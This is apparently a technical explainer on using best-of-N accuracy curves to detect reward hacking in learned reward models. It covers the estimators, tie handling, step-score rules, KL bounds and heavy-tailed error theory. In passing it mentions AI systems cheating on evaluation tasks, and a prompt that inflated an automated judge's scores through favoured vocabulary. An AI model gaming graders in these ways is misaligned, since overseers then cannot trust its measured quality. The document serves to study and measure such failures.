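# Best-of-N Curves as a Test for Reward Hacking in Learned Reward Models

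## Reward models, best-of-N selection and the curve

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, and better responses should get higher scores. Developers of language models train reward models because human judges are slow and expensive and many tasks have no answer key. To test a reward model with a best-of-N curve, the tester samples many responses to each problem, picks the highest-scoring response out of N, and plots how often the pick is correct as N grows. Accuracy that rises and then falls may be a sign of reward hacking, also called overoptimization, in which scores increase because of the reward model's errors without a matching gain in quality.

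### Two kinds of reward model

One common kind learns from human preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". Another's named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised a check against recent sources, and the annotator preferred it. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit a large number of such choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, is

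$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of two points corresponds to a preference probability of 88%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, and a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. In practice developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a head that returns a single number.

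Where an answer key exists, a reward model can be trained on correctness instead. The developer samples solutions, checks each final answer against the key and trains a classifier to predict whether a solution is correct. The classifier's output is the score. In a small example, *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, trains classifiers on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to problems from MATH, a dataset of high-school mathematics, and then uses them to select solutions to problems outside the training set. Process reward models predict whether each step of a solution is correct. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) combines the step scores into one score per solution by taking their geometric mean.

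A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidate answers, such as a reward model trained on correctness, a set of unit tests or a simulator. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which shows the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts for each share of right answers it accepts.

### Proxy reward and true reward

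Either kind of score is a proxy reward, which can be used to select responses but only approximates the true reward, the quality people want. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and there are never enough of their labels. When a classifier is trained on final answers, a sound derivation gets the same label as one that reaches the right answer by luck. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) counts as proxy error both requirements that a score omits, such as resource use in a test suite that never measures it, and requirements that it assesses wrongly, as when a judge credits a stock phrase as valid reasoning.

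On a mathematics problem, the true reward is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, so its mean over problems is accuracy. Essays and advice have no answer key, and collecting enough human judgements for an experiment is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. Its score is the gold reward.

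Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, raise a more basic doubt about whether a numerical true reward exists, beyond the ranking it implies, if people supply only comparisons. They instead measure a win-rate, which is how often the selected response beats a reference response, with ties counting half. The doubt is weak where answers are simply right or wrong, which is a good reason to draw the curve on problems with an answer key when possible.

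### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N has three steps.

1. Sample N responses to the prompt, independently, from a language model.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) write best-of-N selection as a five-line algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The choice depends only on how the N candidates rank, so multiplying every score by ten does not change which one is picked, as Sriraman and Block point out.

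Best-of-N selection does not change the language model's weights, so the same model writes the responses at N = 1 and at N = 512. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the reward model's scores to update the weights, which changes how the model responds. Under best-of-N, the model could have produced any returned response on a single draw, and selection changes only how often each kind of response is returned.

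If exploitation appears as N grows, selection has produced it, without anyone intending it. Khalaf and colleagues compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where each bidder estimates an item's worth with some error and the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high. The highest of many reward model scores also tends to overstate the response's quality.

The term reward hacking has a second use that can mislead here. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, applies it to systems that try to cheat on its tasks. Gao and colleagues also treat a model's active manipulation of the proxy as a separate case, and they did not expect to see it in their experiments because they judged the models too weak for it. A generator whose earlier training rewarded cheating could include attempts to cheat among its candidates, but the curve can turn down even when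 there are none.

### What goes on the axes

The horizontal axis shows N on a logarithmic scale, usually in doublings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) varies N from 1 to 512 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The vertical axis shows accuracy, the share of problems on which the selected answer is correct. At N = 1 there is only one answer to select, so the curve starts at the generator's plain accuracy. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would stay flat at that height.

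The logarithmic scale suits best-of-N selection because each doubling of N has an even chance of changing the selected response, ignoring ties. Adding a single candidate changes the selection half the time when N goes from 1 to 2, but only one time in 512 when N goes from 511 to 512. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of responses, also grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

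The plot should also show the mean proxy score of the same picks. This score never falls on average as N grows, because the highest of N + 1 scores is never lower than the highest of the first N. It would rise even if the scorer only counted commas, so a rising proxy line is no evidence that the reward model works.

Accuracy has no such guarantee. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Yu and colleagues' curves for ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K rise and then fall.

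### Goodhart's law and two definitions of reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In best-of-N, the measure is the reward model's score, and picking the highest-scoring sample makes that score a target.

Researchers derive two definitions of reward hacking from the adage, and the difference between them affects how to read a curve. One is based on the gap between proxy and true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) classifies any case in which the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward as reward hacking. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. Kim and colleagues reduce the gap to a single number by fitting a smooth curve to each reward and dividing the area between the curves by the area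 under the true-reward curve.

The other definition requires true reward to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal version in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy therefore ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen.

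The definition also applies to a best-of-N curve, where the set of policies is best-of-1, best-of-2 and so on up to the largest N tested. Mean proxy score rises with N, so the reward model is hackable on this set exactly when true accuracy is lower at some N than at a smaller one. Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking in nearly these terms, and call the point beyond which more selection lowers true reward the hacking threshold. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also describe overoptimization as a strict fall in true reward, and regard it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the gap to measure misalignment, but applies the term hacking only where true reward degrades.

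*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a stricter definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy that is best by the proxy does worse than the original, unoptimized one. A curve that starts at 65%, peaks at 80% and ends at 72% does not meet this definition, because it ends above its starting point despite the fall.

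A curve can also meet the gap definition without falling. For example, accuracy might reach 80% at N = 32 and stay there to N = 512 while the mean score keeps rising. Wahi reports a similar case from a production system, though it involved rewriting a prompt rather than selecting among responses. The new prompt used vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, and the pass rate for the quality of the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Precision at identifying defects, the system's actual task, did not change.

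The gap between the proxy score and accuracy depends on the units of the score. Wahi warns against comparing gaps across benchmarks without calibration, but the same problem arises within a single plot. Doubling every score makes the proxy line climb twice as steeply, even though the selected answers stay the same. Raw scores and percentages correct have no common scale until someone constructs one. A fall in accuracy needs no such scale, so it is a more reliable sign of reward hacking than the gap. This test misses the plateau in the example above, but a plateau is weak evidence anyway, since it may only mean that the generator never solves the remaining problems.

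### Why fixed pairs of answers are not enough

According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), researchers mainly evaluate reward models by their accuracy on ranked pairs. This is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score, and measuring it takes less compute than producing a best-of-N curve. The paper cautions that this accuracy may be misleading when the benchmark responses differ from those the reward model will score in use.

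Best-of-N selection depends on how a reward model ranks the highest-scoring responses, while accuracy on random pairs mostly measures how it ranks typical ones, which are also what reward models learn from. At N = 512, the selected response is the one that scored highest out of 512. Suppose one response in 200 is wrong but has some feature that earns it a top score, and the reward model ranks everything else perfectly. About 1% of random pairs contain such a response, so accuracy on random pairs is at least 99%. A sample of 512 contains at least one with probability $1 - 0.995^{512}$, or 92%, and best-of-N returns one whenever it does. The selected response would then be right on about 8% of problems at most. The numbers are invented and extreme, but they show that high accuracy on random pairs does little to ensure that the top-scoring response is correct.

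Experimental results are milder. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the ground truth and the others as proxies. Pair accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. They call the relationship weak, though 0.75 seems stronger than that. Their more informative finding is that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to considerably different amounts of overoptimization.

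How well a pair test predicts overoptimization depends on which responses are paired. Kim and colleagues measured overoptimization in 14 reward models and checked which pair tests predicted it. The mathematics pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, set human-written solutions against wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, and scores on them explained at most 3% of the variance. Length may be part of the reason. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and step-by-step machine solutions 407, so a reward model could score well using length alone. When they instead compared three correct with three incorrect responses from a range of models, the test explained 84% or 94% of the variance, depending on the generator.

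Benchmark designers have partly moved in this direction. *RMB* (2024) found that its best-of-N test generally tracked alignment results better than its pairwise test, and four of the nine entries in the comparison table of *RewardBench 2* (2025) go beyond pairs. But *RM-Bench* (2024), which uses only pairs, reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark also gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. A good pairwise test can evidently help in choosing between reward models, but finding the N at which a given reward model starts to do harm requires sampling responses and scoring them. Kim and colleagues used 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, which came to more than 500,000 inferences for each reward model.

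## How the curve is computed from a pool of responses

A tester can compute the whole curve from one large pool of sampled responses to each problem, which takes much less compute than running best-of-N afresh at every N. The calculation only requires counting, for each response, the subsets of size N in which it has the highest reward-model score.

### Building the pool

1. Choose problems whose answers a program can check and which the reward model did not see in training.
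2. Sample M responses to each problem, independently, from one generator with fixed sampling settings.
3. Score every response once with the reward model.
4. Mark each response right or wrong, by comparing its final answer with the key or by running unit tests.
5. For each N up to M, estimate the accuracy of best-of-N on each problem, then average over problems.

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on a language model's own right and wrong solutions and tested them this way. They sampled 128 candidates per test problem and plotted accuracy up to N = 64. They compared final answers with the answer key for GSM8K and ran test cases for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. For each response, the tester has to keep only its score, its final answer and whether it was marked correct.

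Responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer count as wrong, but they belong in the pool because best-of-N could pick them. Responses that the scorer fails to score should also stay in the pool, with the lowest possible score, because dropping them would mean testing a different generator. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, the verifier writes its judgements as text, and a call succeeds only if the text contains a readable score for every step before the last and a readable verdict on the final answer.

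A correct final answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked a sample of responses with correct answers and found that many contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A process reward model that correctly gives such responses low scores may therefore have lower accuracy on the curve.

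### The estimator

The usual formula comes from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper in which Nakano and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser. They wanted to predict how much people would like the best of n answers without running best-of-n repeatedly.

Take one problem and sort its M responses by score, from lowest to highest. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the response at rank $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Now imagine every possible subset of N responses from the pool, and let the reward model pick its favourite from each. The response at rank $i$ is the pick when the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members all rank below it. Only $i-1$ responses rank below it, so this happens in $\binom{i-1}{N-1}$ of the $\binom{M}{N}$ subsets. The share of subsets with a right pick is therefore

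$$\hat{A}_N = \sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\, v_i .$$

The sum starts at $i = N$ because a response with fewer than N − 1 others below it can never win.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many pools would equal the true accuracy of best-of-N. Any N of the M independent responses are a fair sample of N, so the pick from any single subset is correct with probability equal to that accuracy. Averaging over all the subsets leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the noise.

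Suppose a pool holds five responses. Ordered from lowest to highest score, they are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. The table shows the number of subsets in which each response has the highest score.

| N | Subsets | Wins for ranks 1 to 5 | Wins for the right answers (ranks 3 and 4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
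| 4 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises at first because the right answers outrank two of the wrong ones. It then falls because larger subsets are more likely to contain the highest-ranked answer, which is wrong and is selected whenever it is present.

The highest-scoring response in the pool has weight N/M, the chance that a random subset includes it. With M = 128 and N = 64, the top three responses have weights of about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.13, so together they carry 88% of the weight in the estimate for that problem. The right-hand end of the curve is therefore informative about the responses the reward model scores highest, but it is noisy when the pool is small.

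The binomial coefficients can get very large. For example, $\binom{1024}{512}$ has 307 digits. A program can avoid computing them by starting with a weight of $N/M$ at the top rank and multiplying the weight at rank $i$ by $(i-N)/(i-1)$ to get the weight at rank $i-1$.

The formula works for any quantity $v_i$ attached to a response. Hosseini and colleagues use it with right-or-wrong marks, as here, and Gao and colleagues used it for both their gold and their proxy scores. In *WebGPT*, $v_i$ was the score from a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, and the resulting predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64.

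### Fresh draws and resampling with replacement

The obvious alternative is to sample N new responses, record whether the top-scoring one is right, and repeat. *WebGPT* calls this very wasteful because each run uses N responses that aren't reused for any other N. For a curve with points at N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, one run at each point takes 1,023 responses per problem and gives a single right-or-wrong result per point. With 32 repeats, the number Hosseini and colleagues used when they compared this procedure with the formula, it would require 32,736 responses per problem, while the formula could compute the same curve from a pool of 1,024.

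An exact formula removes the error from resampling responses at random, but not the error from having only a finite set of them. *Show Your Work* (2019) separates these two sources of error for the related problem of reporting the best result from many training runs. Hosseini and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the formula as estimating accuracy "efficiently and without variance", since a second pool of 128 responses would still give a somewhat different curve. The curve will usually look smooth because neighbouring points come from the same responses, so its smoothness is little evidence of precision.

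A tester might also reuse the pool by drawing N responses with replacement, which allows the same response to be drawn more than once. A duplicate doesn't add a new candidate, so the draw behaves like best-of-N with a smaller N. For example, 512 draws from a pool of 512 give about 324 different responses on average.

In the five-response example, drawing with replacement gives accuracies of 0.40, 0.48, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.32 for N = 1 to 5. The top-ranked response in the pool is wrong, yet the estimate at N = 5 is 0.32 because the draw misses that response about a third of the time. The curve still peaks, but most of the decline after the peak disappears. This is a serious fault because the test looks for that decline.

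The mean proxy score at each N is an expected maximum, and *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares ways of estimating one. Subsets drawn without repetition give an unbiased estimate, while draws with replacement give one that is too low on average or, at best, exact. For accuracy, drawing with replacement tends to give an estimate that is too low where the true curve is rising and too high where it is falling.

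### Tied scores

The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score, as Hosseini and colleagues note. Their own worked example breaks the assumption. It has ten candidates with these scores and marks:

| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For N = 4, the formula gives 143/210, or 0.681. The tie at 0.3 doesn't affect this result because both responses are right. But one of the two responses at 0.2 is right and the other wrong, and the example lists the wrong one first. Reversing their order would change the result to 149/210, or 0.710, even though the reward model's scores are the same.

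The remedy is to break ties at random and average the estimate over all possible orderings. Each response in a tied group is equally likely to hold any of the group's ranks, so the tester can do this without simulation by replacing each mark in the group with the fraction of the group that is correct. In the example, both responses tied at 0.2 get a mark of one half, and the estimate becomes 146/210, or 0.695.

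A program can also break ties in a biased way without anyone noticing. If it sorts responses stored as (score, mark) pairs, many programming languages will compare the marks when the scores are equal. Right answers then rank above wrong ones in every tie, and the curve comes out too high.

Ties are rare when a reward model outputs a real number at full precision, but other scorers produce many. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) converts verifier scores to 1 or 0 when it measures verification accuracy, including the scores of one verifier that originally outputs a number between 0 and 1. A cutoff of 0.5 makes a response scored 0.51 equal to one scored 0.99. This is reasonable for measuring how often a verifier is right, but the tester should keep the original number for a best-of-N curve.

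If a scorer can only accept or reject, the curve for a single problem has a simple form. Let $q_N$ be the chance that a subset of N contains at least one accepted response. Then

$$\hat{A}_N = q_N\, a + (1-q_N)\, b,$$

where $a$ is the share of accepted responses that are right and $b$ the share of rejected ones. Since $q_N$ can only grow with N, accuracy on that problem moves steadily from its starting level towards $a$. It cannot rise and then fall on any one problem. The average over problems still can, if the problems where selection helps reach their limit sooner than those where it hurts.

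### Combining step scores

A process reward model gives a score to every step, and best-of-N needs one number per response. Three rules are common:

- **Last:** use the score of the final step.
- **Minimum:** use the lowest step score, so that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.
- **Product:** multiply all the step scores together. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does this with the probabilities that each step is free of error.

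The rules can disagree completely. Below are three invented solutions to one problem, with the winner under each rule in bold.

| Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 | **0.98** | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 in each of seven steps | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.48 |
| 0.85, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | **0.75** |

The product favours short solutions, since every extra step with a score below 1 lowers it. The geometric mean, which Kim and colleagues used, corrects for the number of steps and would pick the seven-step solution here. When step scores are only 0 or 1, the product is 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so whole groups of responses tie. *PRISM* ranks solutions first by the verdict on the final answer, with "correct" above "wrong", and then by step ratio, which is the share of correct steps, with neutral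 steps counting half.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the process reward model learned. Some models learn from labels in which a human or another language model judges whether each step is correct. Others learn by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model completes the solution several times from a given step and the label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. The scores from these models estimate the chance of success from each step. The last estimate already accounts for the whole solution, so multiplying it by earlier estimates makes little sense. They therefore recommend the last score for Monte Carlo models, and the product or minimum for the others.

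Their own results only partly fit this. They selected among eight responses from a 7-billion-parameter math model, and the table shows the average percentage accuracy across seven benchmarks for some of the reward models they tested.

| Process reward model | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
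| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The first four models were all trained on Monte Carlo labels, and only one of them did best with the last score. Several of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but the choice of rule can still matter as much as the choice of reward model. It changes EurusPRM-Stage2's result by about four points and determines whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats a simple majority vote, which reached 66.2%.

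Each rule effectively turns one process reward model into a different scorer with its own best-of-N curve. These comparisons stop at N = 8, or show only one rule at N = 64, so they don't show how the rule affects where a curve turns down. A tester should fix the rule before looking at the marks and report it with the curve, because trying all three and publishing the best one would use the answer key to improve the scorer under test.

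### The KL axis

Some plots have KL divergence on the horizontal axis instead of N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes it as a measure of how much optimisation has occurred. Its example is sampling until a response falls in a chosen set. If one response in 64 belongs to the set, the KL divergence is log 64, or 4.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

For best-of-N, the standard formula is

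$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To derive the formula for the KL divergence, let $u$ be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N responses, $u$ has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the selected responses, which is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of N is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

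| N | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 512 | 5.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The largest value of N, 60,000, comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues. Increasing N from 512 to 60,000 takes 117 times as much sampling but does not quite double the KL divergence. Beyond the first few values of N, each doubling of N adds close to 0.69 nats to the divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, of which the reward model prefers one. At most, best-of-N returns the preferred output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.20 nats at N = 8 and grows without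 limit as N increases.

The bound is close to the true value when the N responses are unlikely to include duplicates. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. Duplicates are usually very unlikely among mathematical solutions hundreds of tokens long, but may not be among one-word answers.

Beirami and colleagues also assume that every response has a different score, so ties make the formula inaccurate even when all the texts differ. Suppose a verifier accepts half of all responses and gives each accepted response a score of 1. Best-of-N can then do no more than restrict sampling to the accepted half, so the KL divergence is again at most log 2. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the generator's probability for the selected response, and it was closer to the true value in their tests. For most curves it is simpler to plot against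 N, which is exact, and add the KL formula as a second scale labelled as an upper bound.

### Reference curves

A best-of-N curve is hard to interpret on its own, since a score of 70% could be excellent on one set of problems and poor on another. Four other lines, all computed from the same pool of responses, provide points of comparison.

**Random choice** appears as a flat line at the share of correct responses in the pool, averaged over problems. Wherever the best-of-N curve drops below this line, choosing by the reward model's scores is less accurate than choosing at random.

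**Majority vote** returns the most common final answer among the N responses and uses no reward model. It has no formula as simple as the one for best-of-N, so the tester draws many random subsets without replacement and averages the results. Hosseini and colleagues used 256 trials. The program must count 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and it should break ties at random. The vote is a hard baseline to beat. At N = 8, the first three process reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained averaged between 64.4% and 65.5%, below the vote's 66.2%. Majority voting does not suit code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Its accuracy can also fall as N grows on problems where the most common answer is wrong.

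A weighted vote combines the two approaches. *Trust, But Verify* multiplies the number of votes for each answer by a smoothed average of the verifier's scores for that answer. This uses the reward model differently, so its curve should have its own label.

**The oracle curve** shows how often a subset of N contains at least one right answer. If $c$ of the M responses are right, the estimate for that problem is

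$$1 - \binom{M-c}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

No selector can do better than the oracle. With 64 responses on six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report 76.3% for the oracle, 56.3% for majority vote, and 60.5% for the best of their reward models. The pool therefore contained enough correct responses to gain 20 points over majority vote, but the best reward model gained only 4.2.

**The mean proxy score** comes from the main formula with the proxy score at rank $i$ in place of $v_i$. It needs its own vertical axis. Gao and colleagues shift the scores so that the generator's unselected responses average zero, so the line starts at zero and shows only the gain from selection.

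In the five-response example, the responses have scores of 1 to 5. The right answer is 12, which two responses give, and the three wrong responses give 9, 15 and 15. These values produce the following lines.

| N | Best-of-N | Random choice | Majority vote | Oracle | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
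| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

At N = 4, every subset contains a correct answer and the mean score is still rising, but the reward model picks a correct answer only 20% of the time, compared with 40% for random choice.

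## Why accuracy rises and then falls

Accuracy on a best-of-N curve starts to fall when the highest-scoring responses are wrong more often than those scored just below them.

### The curve for a single problem

Take one problem and rank every response the generator could give by its proxy reward. A response's score quantile $u$ is the share of responses that score below it, so a response at $u = 0.99$ is at the edge of the top 1%. Let $a(u)$ be the chance that a response at quantile $u$ is correct. The best of N responses has density $N u^{N-1}$ over quantiles, as in the derivation of the KL formula, so accuracy at N is

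$$A(N) = \int_0^1 a(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du .$$

The generator and the reward model together determine $a(u)$, and N only changes how much weight each $u$ gets. Half of all picks come from the highest-scoring 8% of responses at N = 8, the top 1.1% at N = 64 and the top 0.14% at N = 512. Accuracy at large N therefore depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring responses.

A comparison of N with N + 1 shows exactly when the curve falls. Draw N + 1 responses and discard one at random, which leaves a fair sample of N. The discarded response is the winner with probability 1/(N + 1), and then the runner-up takes its place. If $B(N+1)$ is the chance that the runner-up is correct, then

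$$A(N+1) - A(N) = \frac{A(N+1) - B(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Accuracy falls from N to N + 1 exactly when the second-highest-scoring of N + 1 responses is right more often than the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that 40% of the responses to a problem are correct. Another 59.8% are ordinary errors, all of which score below the correct answers, and the last 0.2% are errors that score above everything else. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains no top-ranked error and at least one correct answer, so

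$$A(N) = 0.998^N - 0.598^N .$$

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.975 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 11, and from N = 458 onwards the reward model does worse than random choice.

Accuracy rises quickly because $0.598^N$, the chance of drawing only ordinary errors, almost vanishes within a dozen samples. It falls over hundreds of samples because the top-ranked errors are rare. If they were ten times rarer, at 0.02%, the peak would move only from N = 11 to N = 15, but accuracy at N = 512 would be 90% instead of 36%. At least in this example, the depth of the fall is a much better guide than the position of the peak to how common these errors are.

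Khalaf and colleagues produced a similar pattern deliberately. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt from a summarisation dataset and set the proxy equal to the true reward for most of them. For the few percent with the highest proxy scores, they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. The mean true reward of the best-of-N pick rose and then fell as N increased.

### Why noise alone need not cause a fall

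Random error in the scores makes the highest score an overestimate, an effect called the winner's curse, but this alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. A response can be worse than its score suggests and still be better than the responses scored below it.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let the proxy reward be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If $X$ has a normal distribution, then

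$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} + \varepsilon .$$

If the noise is also normal, $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the noise stays within a narrow range, $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ as the range shrinks. The fraction is positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward, no matter how noisy the scores are.

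Suppose that true reward and noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction is then one half, and selection gives these averages:

| N | Proxy reward of the pick | True reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between the two columns keeps growing, which counts as reward hacking under the gap definition, but true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a name from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. Since gold reward did fall in their experiments, they conclude that either the noise violated these assumptions or something other than noise contributed.

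The argument also holds for right-or-wrong answers, even though correctness is not normally distributed. Suppose 40% of responses are correct, and that correct responses score 2 plus noise while wrong ones score 0 plus noise. If the noise is standard normal, 83% of responses scoring 2 and 99.6% of those scoring 4 are correct. The share of correct responses approaches 100% as the score increases, so the best-of-N curve only rises.

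### Heavy-tailed errors

The picture changes if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy reward equal to true reward plus an independent error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and true reward has a finite mean and sufficiently lighter tails, then

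$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward} \mid \text{proxy reward} \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}].$$

Extreme selection is therefore no better than no selection. An extremely high score almost always comes from one enormous error, and such an error is about equally likely whether the response is good or bad. Selection does help if the error has a light enough tail, meaning that the ratio of the chance of an error above $t+1$ to the chance of one above $t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. In that case, if true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold increases.

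Both theorems concern selection above a fixed threshold, but they also apply to best-of-N. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the generator's responses that score higher. Best-of-N therefore selects above a threshold equal to the runner-up's score, which rises as N grows.

The example with 40% correct responses shows how much the tails of the noise matter. The table gives the percentage of responses at each score that are correct, for normal noise and for two distributions with heavier tails, Laplace and Cauchy. Laplace noise has an exponential tail, on the border between light and heavy, and Cauchy noise is heavy-tailed.

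| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 83 | 77 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 83 | 69 |
| 10 | 100 | 83 | 51 |
| 50 | 100 | 83 | 42 |

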